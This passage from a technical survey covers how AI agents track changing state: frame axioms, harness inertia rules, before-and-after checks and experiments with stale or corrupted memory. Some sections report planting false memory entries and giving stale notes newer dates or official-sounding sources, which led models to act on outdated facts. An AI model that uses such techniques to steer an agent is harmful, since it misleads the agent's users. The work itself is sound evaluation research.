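Frame axioms also can't prevent some wrong predictions. In one case, the model predicted that taking a soap bottle from a bin would succeed, because its stored examples included a successful pickup, but the game returned "Nothing happens." A frame axiom specifies what an action leaves unchanged when it succeeds. This action failed for a reason the model had not learned, so this is an instance of the qualification problem.

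### Inertia rules for agent software

*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) uses inertia to describe the harness instead of the agent's surroundings. Many harnesses can add or remove tools during a task, and Ji's theory is meant to help developers predict what the agent will be able to do after such a change.

Every fact in the theory needs a cause. If an action changed the fact, one of the theory's laws has to supply the cause. If the fact kept its old value, an inertia rule lets it count as its own cause. The theory applies this rule to every basic fact automatically, so a developer only has to write down the effects of actions. The rule does not apply to facts that depend on other facts. For example, a calculator is ready for use if the harness has registered it and the task is unfinished. The theory derives readiness again in every state, so the calculator cannot stay "ready" after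 the task ends.

Ji compared the theory with three real harnesses. One of them, DeepSeek Harness, has an optional plugin that blocks an agent from changing a file unless the agent has seen the current version. Ji describes the plugin with two facts, "seen" and "fresh". Reading the file makes both true, a write by an outside program makes "fresh" false, and the agent can change the file only when both are true.

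In the recorded test, an outside program changed the file after the agent's last edit, and the plugin refused the agent's next write. Later, with the plugin unloaded, an outside program changed the file again, and the agent's write went through and replaced the other program's text. The theory correctly predicted the outcome of every operation Ji attempted: 39 in DeepSeek Harness, 24 in a harness called Pi and 13 in OpenHands, including 15 refusals. These were short scripted workflows, so they provide little evidence about larger ones. Planning with the theory can also be slow. In generated examples, finding a sequence that used 64 tools took a median of 195 seconds, and no run with 128 tools finished within the 20-minute limit.

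### A lock that changes silently

In Ji's model, an outside write makes "fresh" false because the model includes outside writes as actions, and the test supplies each one when it happens. Without those actions, inertia would keep "fresh" true, and the model would predict that the agent's write succeeds. The real plugin would refuse that write because it checks the file's current version.

Reiter's formula has the same limit. Suppose a colleague unlocks B from another computer at step 10. The agent itself never performed unlock(B), so the formula implies that B is still locked at step 30. Brachman and Levesque list hidden outside actions among the things this version of the situation calculus cannot handle. A designer can correct the formula by adding the colleague's unlocking as another action, but the agent will still get the wrong answer because it doesn't know that the colleague acted.

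A more cautious theory would let the colleague unlock B at any moment without the agent noticing. The agent would then know that B is locked only at the moment it reads B's state, and one step later B may or may not be locked. This conclusion is correct but of little use to the agent. The theory might still help the agent decide what to read again. If colleagues can unlock files but not move them, the agent can rely on the locations it read earlier and should recheck only the locks.

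A later reading can also contradict what the agent already believes. Suppose the agent is certain that B is locked, then reads the lock and gets "unlocked". Under Belle's definitions, this rules out every arrangement the agent thought possible. An agent with no possible arrangements left counts as knowing everything, including that B is both locked and unlocked. A working agent has to give up the old fact about B and keep the rest of what it knows, which requires more than a successor state axiom.

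Silent changes therefore limit the objection as well as the remedies. Even a perfect set of frame axioms that took no effort to write would not reveal the colleague's change to the agent.

### Comparing before and after

A harness can test whether other facts persisted instead of assuming it. Before the agent moves A, the harness reads all six facts about the three files. After the move, it reads them again and lists the differences. The move passes if

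`changed facts ⊆ permitted changes`

which means that every fact that changed is on the permitted list. For this move, the list contains only A's location. If the archive locked A on arrival, A's lock shows up as a second difference and the harness reports it. The comparison would also reveal that a colleague unlocked B during the move, though not who did it.

The frame axioms for the move reappear here as five equations, such as "B's lock is the same before and after". They were premises in the situation calculus, but here they may be false, so the harness checks them against the file system.

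The agent benchmark AppWorld grades agents this way. Its tasks take place in simulated apps for shopping, payments, email and the like. An agent can usually complete a task in several ways, so the tests compare the databases before and after the task instead of checking the agent's steps. An agent that orders the right phone charger but also cancels a different order fails, because the cancellation is collateral damage. Programmers can do a similar check with version control, which can list every tracked file that differs from the last saved version.

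The comparison covers only the facts that the harness reads. If the harness reads locations and locks but not owners, the comparison misses a change of owner. It also misses a change that is reversed before the second reading, such as when a colleague opens a lock and closes it again. It detects damage only afterward, so the harness needs a way to undo it. After the second reading, the agent must again assume that the results still hold.

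### Who lists the permitted changes

Software engineers had the same difficulty describing what a procedure does. The usual description has a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter gave examples in which such descriptions become long, cumbersome and hard to change. They traced this to the lack of a way to say that a procedure changes nothing else, and related it to the frame problem, which Reiter had worked on.

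A "modifies" clause is one way to express it. For moving a file, the description might be:

`move(file, folder)`

`modifies: location(file)`

`ensures: location(file) = folder`

Everything the clause leaves out must stay the same. Each kind of action needs one clause, so moving, locking and unlocking files need three, however many files there are. A verification program can sometimes prove that code obeys its clause before the code runs, whereas a before-and-after comparison checks one run at a time.

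The tool's author is the obvious person to write the clause, but tools change. Borgida and colleagues found the problem especially acute in object-oriented programs, where a new type of object inherits the descriptions of an older one. Suppose one programmer writes the move procedure for ordinary folders, and another later adds the archive as a special kind of folder that locks its files. The inherited clause permits only a change of location, so the archive violates it unless someone rewrites it.

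Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, proposes replacing hand-written clauses with a method that infers the permitted changes from the postcondition. In the example, the postcondition mentions only the file's location, so the location may change and the lock may not. The method then computes what the code can change and compares that with what is permitted. This requires knowing when two names refer to the same thing. If A and B are two names for one file, locking A also locks B, and a clause that permits a change only to A's lock is misleading. Reiter's formulas have a similar weakness, because they treat lock(A) and lock(B) as different actions.

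Inference saves the work of writing a separate list, but it depends on a complete postcondition. If the author of the archive never mentioned locking, the method will report a correct archive as faulty. This is arguably the better mistake, since the report brings the undocumented lock to someone's attention.

The developer of an agent's tool can list what one call may change, but not what a whole task may change. Moving a file to the archive is a permitted effect of the move tool even when the user wanted that file to stay in drafts. In AppWorld, the task writers also write the tests and know what each request is meant to achieve, but they still have to allow for harmless differences between ways of completing it. An agent that reads an email to find an address may mark it as read. A test that forbids this would fail a good solution, while a test that permits any change to the mailbox would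 miss a deleted message.

Outside a benchmark, a user who asks the file agent to tidy up the drafts folder does not supply a list of permitted changes. The agent could write one itself, for example that it will move files but not rename, delete or unlock any. To do so, it must decide which changes are relevant, and the formulas do not determine that. If the agent writes the list after it has acted, it can add its own mistakes to the permitted changes, so the harness should store the list before the agent changes anything, and ideally show it to the user then.

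## Whether a correct record leads to a correct action

An agent can read a complete and accurate state record and still do the wrong thing. A correct record should prevent nearly all persistence failures if they come from missing information, but if they come from missing computation, the agent still has to work out what the recorded facts allow it to do.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi tested these explanations on a task much like the file agent's. They used two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and switched written reasoning on and off within the same model.

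### A task with changing locks

The agent manages three log files (alpha, beta and gamma) and a file called report. Each file is in either /logs or /archive and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has eight turns and can issue one command per turn. It must move every unlocked log file from /logs to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report locked at the end.

The opening message lists all four locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock of a random file. It announces which file it flipped but not the new value, so the agent has to work that out:

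`lock now = (last known lock + flips since then) mod 2`

Here 1 means locked and 0 means unlocked. All commands and replies stay in the prompt, so the agent always has the evidence it needs.

In one recorded episode, Qwen3-8B played without reasoning. Alpha was already in /archive, and report stayed locked throughout. The last two columns show the actual locks after each turn.

| Turn | Command | Reply | Beta | Gamma |
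|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | locked | locked |
| 1 | go to /logs | done | locked | locked |
| 2 | list files | beta, gamma; job flips gamma | locked | unlocked |
| 3 | check gamma | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 4 | move gamma | moved; job flips beta | unlocked | unlocked |
| 5 | check beta | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| 6 | move beta | moved; job flips beta | locked | unlocked |
| 7 | check beta | locked | locked | unlocked |
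| 8 | finish | | locked | unlocked |

Gamma started locked and had one flip before turn 3, so its lock was (1 + 1) mod 2 = 0, or unlocked. Beta's lock at turn 7 was (1 + 2) mod 2 = 1, or locked. The agent used turns to check three answers it could have worked out. It succeeded by re-querying the environment, which agents without reasoning did often. Qwen3-8B made about three checks per episode without reasoning and about half as many with it.

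The episode would have been harder if the agent had checked beta at turn 4 instead of moving gamma, and the job had then flipped gamma back to locked. The prompt would still have contained the reply "unlocked" from turn 3, but moving gamma at turn 5 would have broken the rule.

### Reasoning now and reasoning kept

Written reasoning could help this agent in two ways. The model can try to work out the current locks just before a command, and it can consult reasoning kept from earlier turns as notes. Mouseli and Moayedi varied these separately. For example, an agent could reason at every turn while the program deleted each passage of reasoning before the next turn.

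The table shows the violation rate, the share of attempts to move or delete a file in /logs that targeted a locked file. The last column comes from longer episodes with sixteen turns and seven flips.

| Agent | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasons now, keeps only old commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasons now, keeps old replies too | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
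| Reasons now, keeps old reasoning too | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In short episodes, nearly all the benefit came from reasoning at the current turn. For Qwen3-8B, also keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate by only half a point, which could be chance. In the longer episodes, it lowered the rate by 2.8 points, so notes may matter more as the number of events grows.

Seeing old reasoning also helped an agent that did no new reasoning. On 400 saved decisions, it cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 21 to 5 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 39 to 5. Part of the drop came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B also made fewer safe moves of log files. It made 24 with the old reasoning in view, compared with 67 when it did new reasoning and saw only old commands.

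Keeping its reasoning may also help an agent finish its task. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 53% to 65%, apparently because the agent more often locked the report before the end.

Models from other developers can depend on their old reasoning far more. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted the reasoning from earlier turns of tool-using sessions but kept the calls and results. Scores changed by at most about three points for three Qwen3 models, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, but fell from 19% to 3% for GLM-Z1-9B and from 52% to under 1% for Baichuan-M2-32B. In one task, Baichuan needed four calls with its old reasoning but stopped after one without it. This looks more like losing track of the task than getting a fact wrong, so the old reasoning probably did more than record state.

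The effect is uncertain even for Qwen3. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping old reasoning gave a gain of about 2% to 5% on the same benchmark's multi-turn tests.

### An accurate table is not enough

To test the value of correct information, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and inserted different text just before the next command. One of the inserted texts was an accurate table of every file's lock and location. The entries below show violations out of attempts.

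| Inserted text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The table lowered the violation rate per attempt but left it well above the rate with the model's own reasoning. It also made the models attempt many more moves. Qwen3-8B checked a lock on 155 of the 400 prompts without the table and on only 18 with it, while its move commands rose from 79 to 148. As a result, its total violations increased from 21 to 32. Qwen3.5-9B's total hardly changed.

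The models had clearly read the table, since they distinguished locked files from unlocked ones almost perfectly when asked about a particular file. They still sometimes moved files that the table listed as locked.

The full episodes contain similar evidence. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule on log files 112 times, and in 106 of those cases the last stated value was "locked" and no flip had followed. In those 106, the model only had to apply the rule to a fact already in the prompt, without combining any events.

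The dots test whether extra text helps regardless of its content, and they did not help. This result fits the serial computation argument, since dots do not carry intermediate results forward.

No version of the experiment combined the table with reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that a correct table cannot replace reasoning in these models, but not how much the table would help an agent that reasons.

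### Notes overtaken by a later event

A note can also become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 decisions per model where the agent's latest note on a log file correctly described it as unlocked. They then had the background job lock that file, with the usual announcement.

Without current reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when its old notes stayed, and in 10 when the program had removed them. But in another 75 cases, where the notes correctly described a file as locked, they cut unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

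Reasoning at the current turn made Qwen3-8B respond much more to the announcement, but it still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the job had also flipped that file earlier, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 of them, it wrote that the file had flipped "again". In a new run, labelling each announcement with the command it followed halved these errors, from 26 to 13. The model lacked the correct lock value in these cases, so an accurate table might well have helped.

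Qwen3.5-9B behaved differently. It made 20 unsafe moves without notes and 17 with them, so the notes did no extra harm. With notes and current reasoning, it made only one unsafe move, and it often avoided others by checking the file first.

### Swapped reasoning

If the command depends on the reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the command even when the history stays the same. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in one log file's opening lock. They had the model reason about each history, then swapped the two passages of reasoning.

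In 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning, but it did in 43 when given reasoning written for the version where the file was unlocked. When that reasoning came with the history it was written for, the model moved the file in 45 pairs, so the history itself made almost no difference. Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results. Swapping the reasoning also led Qwen3-8B to move the locked file when it had to infer the lock from a flip.

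They then reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock, without changing the rest of the reasoning. Only one pair showed a change in whether the model moved the file. One edited passage read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the model left the file alone. The command seems to depend more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the facts behind it.

Old notes show a similar pattern, but it is clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. Without current reasoning, this model made 39 violations in 400 decisions with no notes, 24 with only sentences that stated a lock, and 8 with sentences that combined a lock with an action, such as a plan to move the file. A state table contains no conclusions about what to do, which may be why it helped so little.

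### Larger models and other developers

Current reasoning helped at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It helped least at 14 billion, where it lowered the violation rate by 11.5 points, compared with about 20 points at 4 and 8 billion. A model of 14 billion parameters is still small, so these runs are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes the closest test on a larger model. The agent carries out a procurement project whose steps depend on each other. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent must carry out each step once unless the user orders it redone, and must refuse steps that are blocked or cancelled.

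The experiment compared four ways of using the project's state. In the first three, the agent saw the conversation alone, the conversation with an always accurate checklist, or the conversation with a direct instruction such as "ALREADY DONE". In the fourth and strictest, the agent got the instruction and software blocked any action that broke the rules. Each score is the share of projects that the agent, running on Qwen3-235B, completed without an error.

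| Help | 10 steps | 15 steps | 10 steps, with reasoning | 15 steps, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 50% | 80% | 63% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 59% | 80% | 88% |
| Instructions | 84% | 87% | 88% | 95% |
| Instructions and refusals | 98% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

Without reasoning, the checklist helped somewhat and the instructions helped much more. In one episode the agent acknowledged that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist", then carried it out again. An agent given instructions only has to follow them, without working out from the recorded state what to do next. These results support the file lock result and come from a model about thirty times as large.

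Without reasoning, the agent also did better with a status list it wrote itself, scoring 70% and 79%, even though nothing checked the list for errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing the state affects behaviour more strongly than reading it.

With reasoning, the checklist did not raise the score in the 10-step projects, but it raised the score by 25 points in the 15-step projects, which had more dependencies. The file lock experiment lacked this combination, and the result suggests that a reasoning agent can use a record well once the state is complicated enough. A stronger model may not need a record for projects of this length. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning and a clear statement of the rule, got all 32 of its projects right from the conversation alone.

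Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small maze. The model saw the whole maze at every step, so no state was hidden. They estimated from its activations where the model took itself to be, and from its past choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated:

`gap = value of the best action given the belief − value of the action taken`

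Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the model's position became harder to read from its activations. The model also tended to follow reasoning transplanted from another decision, as the Qwen models had. The gap is weak evidence because, before reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

Frontier models can also state a problem correctly and handle it badly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), an agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems such as port congestion come and go. Each week, it must write down what it believes is happening before it places an order. A score of 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and a score of 1 matches a statistical policy that sees the same reports as the agent.

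Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two did worse than the simple rule. Those two named problems slightly faster and ran out of stock least often in the weeks they diagnosed correctly, but they seem to have paid too much for protection. Deciding how much to spend on a port delay is harder than leaving a locked file alone, so more of the task remains after a correct diagnosis.

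### Where supplying the true state works

Accurate information has large effects when the agent lacks it. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one model to plan and another to carry out the plan in grid puzzles. The two often disagreed about what was on the board. With GPT-5.6 models in both roles, supplying the true state cut disagreements from 62% to 7% of handovers and raised success from 47% to 84%.

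Some of these disagreements arose because the models misread screenshots and so lacked correct information. Describing the board in text reduced the disagreements for the stronger pairs. The supplied facts were also selected for the task and could include whether an action's preconditions held. A fact like "the path is blocked" is closer to a decision than a row in a table of locks is. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol handed it back to the planner 0.4% of the time without help and 94.5% of the time with relevant facts. Random facts in the same format had no such effect.

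Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When History Lies*, replaced misleading histories with summaries of the true state. A misleading history might contain a failed tool call with a wrong argument name, which the model then copies. The summary raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 66% to 88%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 57% to 66%. Both models were also more accurate with the summary than with the original histories without the misleading part, which gave 72% and 58%.

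These summaries contained only what mattered for the next decision, because their makers knew what that decision was. An agent keeping its own record rarely knows this, so the measured gain is closer to an upper limit than to the gain from an ordinary record.

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an accurate state in three simple games. The agents wrote out reasoning before each action, so this test again combines a record with current reasoning. The state helped most in a game where the agent searches a tree and must remember which branches it has not explored. It made little difference in a game where the agent moves across a grid. Larger Qwen3 models tended to gain more from the state than smaller ones, after adjusting for their higher starting scores. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models stop needing records, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

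The file lock experiment also left the whole history in the prompt, so the agent could have worked out everything in the table from that history. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found that models can put off working out the state until they answer, as long as the transcript fits in the prompt. A stored record can help when the transcript is too long to fit.

Suppose the application in the recorded episode had cut the reply from turn 2 to save space. The agent would have known that gamma started locked, but not that the job had flipped its lock. Careful reasoning would have led it to conclude that gamma was still locked, so it would have left the file unlocked. To avoid this, it would have needed a note of the flip or another check of gamma's lock.

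## How records go wrong and why agents trust them

The state table in the file lock experiment was always accurate, but an agent's own records are less reliable. The line "B drafts, locked" may be wrong because the agent misread B's lock, a later summary garbled the line, or a colleague has since unlocked B. When the agent reads the line at step 30, nothing in it shows that it is wrong.

### Entries that were false when written

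*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of its models, describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, built the software around the model. The agent kept a list of goals, summarised its history every 100 turns, and condensed those summaries every 1,000 turns.

In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. The agent had apparently learned the remake's version in training, and it spent many hours looking for the TEA.

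False information about the game sometimes got into both the agent's goals and its summary. Google calls this "context poisoning" and says it could take a very long time to undo. The agent kept pursuing impossible goals. In one case, it reasoned that entering and leaving a house might make a guard move. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and looked for errors. This reviewer had no independent source of information about the game, and it caused some of the fixations itself.

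*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such entries occur in memory systems, programs that extract facts from conversations, store them as entries and retrieve the relevant ones later. The conversations came from 20 simulated users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years. In one example, the assistant wrongly calls a user's friend Mark, the user calls him Joseph, and the system stores "Mark".

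GPT-4o graded the stored entries of the five systems that let the researchers read them, and the entries' accuracy ranged from 32% to 62%. Accuracy was 86% to 92% among entries that matched a fact the system was supposed to store, so most of the errors were in extra entries. These entries were facts about people, which a system has to pick out of casual talk. Copying a file's location from a tool's reply should be easier.

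The systems were worse at updating. Five of the six that Chen and colleagues tested missed more than half of the changes, often because they had never stored the original fact. Newer systems do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports that a small model trained for this job made 94.6% of the updates correctly on the same conversations and missed 5.1%.

### Entries lost or distorted in rewriting

A correct record can also become wrong when a model condenses it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives a constructed example from customer support. Two accurate notes record that a user reported defective headphones and asked about a refund after returning them. In the faulty summary, the user wants to keep the headphones and get a replacement, so the agent opens the wrong kind of ticket.

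The damage can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a list of lessons after each. By the tenth round through the puzzles, it solved only 10 of the 19 when given its list. When it instead wrote the list in a single update from all the solutions, it still solved all 19, so the solutions were not the problem.

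The model grouped puzzles that did not belong together, and it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Each rewrite started from the previous one, so small errors carried over. These memories held lessons about solving puzzles, but a file agent could likewise drop a condition from a fact about its environment by shortening "the archive locks PDF files on arrival" to "the archive locks files on arrival".

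Accuracy also declined with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still a net gain from memory.

Keeping the original material helps. In a related test, agents that could choose how to store past solutions mostly kept them unedited, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. An agent that keeps a tool's original reply can check a suspicious summary against it. Keeping the reply does not help when the record is stale, because the reply is just as old.

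A wrong value in an agent's memory seems harder to correct than a missing one. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memories of agents that handle text and images. Distorted entries raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted entry. 80% of the distorted entries were still in memory at the end of the conversation, compared with 65% of the entries with something left out.

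Distorted memory entries raised failures by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when something did. When the model had to diagnose the problem without feedback, in two thirds of cases it found nothing wrong. With feedback, it usually attributed the failure to the step that produced the answer, because the distorted entry appeared to support that answer.

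### How a false entry leads to others

Suppose again that the file agent overlooks a failed attempt to move C. Its memory file might then develop like this:

`step 5: C is in the archive`

`step 12: drafts contains only B`

`step 20: B is obsolete, so drafts can go`

Only the first line misreports an event. The agent inferred the other two from its notes, and the inferences are sound if B is obsolete. At step 21, the agent deletes the drafts folder, including C.

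Correcting the first line at step 15 would not have been enough, because "drafts contains only B" would still be there. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects the agent's behaviour from one that also produces new entries, and notes that deleting the original entry leaves the new ones in place.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) measured how far such errors spread. A model worked through a chain of calculations, relying at each step on a condensed memory of the earlier steps, and the experimenters planted one false subtotal. In the longest chains, a Llama model got an average of 7.3 of the 8 later steps wrong and a Claude Sonnet model got 7.0 wrong, but neither got any wrong without the planted error. A correction at the end restored the right answer in at most 19% of cases, and in at most 8% for chains of four or more steps.

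Keeping the source figures in memory let the two models correct themselves after one wrong step, but only while the figures fitted in the available space. The models recovered in 75% and 69% of cases with four steps, but never with eight, when the figures no longer fitted.

A false entry can also last because it changes what the agent looks at next. An agent that believes C is in the archive has no reason to list the drafts folder. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates this route from the direct one, in which memory updates preserve the error. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, wrong entries about a user's preferences lasted mainly because they stayed in memory, while wrong plans lasted more because of how they changed the user's later questions.

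One remedy is to link each entry to the entries it came from. *PACMI* (2026) uses such links to re-evaluate everything that depends on an outdated entry, and keeps the old versions as history. Nilsson and Fikes did much the same for derived statements in STRIPS. In the file agent's case, correcting the line about C would flag the lines from steps 12 and 20. The method works only if someone notices the first error and the agent has recorded the links correctly.

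### Entries that became stale

The cyclist Peter Sagan rode for the team Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. An agent that stored both facts has two notes that were accurate when written, but one is now stale. If a user asks which team Sagan rides for, both notes match the question about equally well because both contain his name.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested search on 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as teams, employers and political offices. A standard search, which ranks entries by how similar they are in meaning to the question, put an outdated version of the fact first 53% of the time.

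*Fortunate Recall* (2026) estimates the cost of such retrievals. Its agents passed 75.8% of tests when the retrieved entries contained no harmful stale information, and 6.0% when they did. If π is the share of tests with harmful stale entries, then

`pass rate = (1 − π) × 0.758 + π × 0.060`

One memory system retrieved stale entries in 27% of tests and another in 8%. The formula predicts pass rates of 57% and 70%, a gap of 13 points, and the actual gap was 12. Some tests may be both harder for other reasons and more likely to trigger retrieval of stale entries, so the formula probably overstates how much removing those entries would raise the pass rate.

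*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) studies changes that nobody states outright. For example, a user mentions that they cycle to work every day, then months later asks for advice about a broken leg. The second message never mentions cycling, but an assistant should no longer suggest a bike route. This resembles the ramification problem. In simpler scenarios, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

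Each of the 400 scenarios has three questions. For the cyclist, the direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. The loaded question asks for a maintenance plan and treats the old fact as still true by stating that the user rides every day. The ordinary request asks for a commute plan for this week.

| Change | Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem |
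|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact | Direct | 92% | 35% | 30% | 91% |
| | Loaded | 30% | 2% | 0% | 78% |
| | Ordinary | 71% | 29% | 11% | 32% |
| Related fact | Direct | 69% | 9% | 9.5% | 89% |
| | Loaded | 14% | 2% | 0% | 75% |
| | Ordinary | 55% | 17% | 1.5% | 43% |
| Overall | | 55.2% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among models without a special memory system. It usually identified a fact as outdated when asked, but tended to answer as if the fact were still true when a user assumed it was. A few of the scenarios may be unfair. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry heat, and the assistant is expected to infer that the user has moved, though the user might be on holiday.

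Most memory systems barely helped. Chao and colleagues examined one, LightMem, in detail. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in memory.

When CUPMem, the researchers' own system, stores new evidence, it keeps each affected entry, replaces it or marks it as stale. It also searches related topics, so after a leg injury it checks entries about commuting. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was smallest on ordinary requests, where the assistant has to use the corrected record without a hint that it matters.

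### The Memory Trust Gap

An agent often sees a stale note alongside the current value. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested what makes a model follow the note. The tests used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 300 short tasks, each with three possible actions, such as booking one of three rooms.

The tasks form two suites of 150. In the Benefit suite, the model needs the stored note, for example to book the user's usual airline. Without a note, the models guessed correctly 35% to 37% of the time. With a stale note, they followed it 92% to 100% of the time. Nothing in the prompt showed that the note was out of date, so this is hardly a failure of judgement. In a variant where memory contained both the old and the current value, the two smaller models chose the old one half the time and the two larger ones almost never did.

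The Safety suite also gives the current value in the prompt, as a dated entry from an authoritative source. For example, a calendar might show Room B while an old note gives Room A. Without the note, all four models were right at least 98% of the time, so any drop in accuracy comes from the note. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note more convincing in stages, mainly by giving it a newer date.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
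|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a plain stale note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Followed the most convincing version | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The larger models ignored the plain note completely, but they were the easiest to mislead when the note looked newer than the calendar entry. In that case, the 8B model booked Room A every time.

Hu and Ramachandran independently varied four features of the stale note to find out which mattered. The note either had a label marking it as a note or had no label, was dated before or after the current entry, had a plain or an official-sounding source, and came last or first in the prompt, which gives 16 versions of each task. The effect of a feature is the average rate of following the note in the eight versions with that feature, minus the average in the other eight.

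| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Newer date | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| First position | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The figures are percentage points. A newer date had by far the largest effect on the 4B and 8B models, and a difference of one day was enough. These models also read dates more accurately in a separate test, which may be why a false date misled them more. Dates had a similar effect on two larger Llama models but almost none on a Llama model with one billion parameters.

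Trusting the newer of two entries is a sensible rule, but it failed here because the date was misleading. Agents could easily create misleading dates themselves. If the file agent copies "B is locked" from step 2 into a summary at step 30 and the software dates the summary, the old reading gets a new date. The date should therefore show when the reading was taken.

The problem also occurs with documents. In the Safety suite, the three smaller models followed a stale value more often when the prompt presented it as a document rather than a memory.

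Written reasoning did not reduce reliance on stale notes, but the reported test used only the Benefit suite, where the prompt contains nothing to reason from. Written reasoning could plausibly help in the Safety suite, as it did in the file lock task. All the models were small, so the results may not apply to today's strongest models.

### Dates and sources

Hu and Ramachandran also tested remedies. They gave the models a stale entry and a current one with no markings, then added accurate dates and sources, and finally removed the stale entry. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

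| Entries in the prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both, with dates and sources | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Current one only | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dates and sources helped all four models, especially the larger ones. Removing the stale entry worked for all four, but it requires knowing which entry is stale. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them follow the stale entry more often.

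Murshed got a similar result with search. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current fact first 92.5% of the time, but the outdated version usually stayed in the list. One of the two models gave worse answers with sorted lists than with unsorted ones. In another comparison, two storage methods returned the same first entry for every question, but only one had removed the old versions. When the entries showed no dates, the models were 29.5 and 65.6 points more accurate using the store without old versions.

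To overwrite an old version, the software must recognise that two entries describe the same fact. Matching full names put the current fact first for 97% of questions. This fell to 17% when later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. Adding a list of alternative names raised it to 78%.

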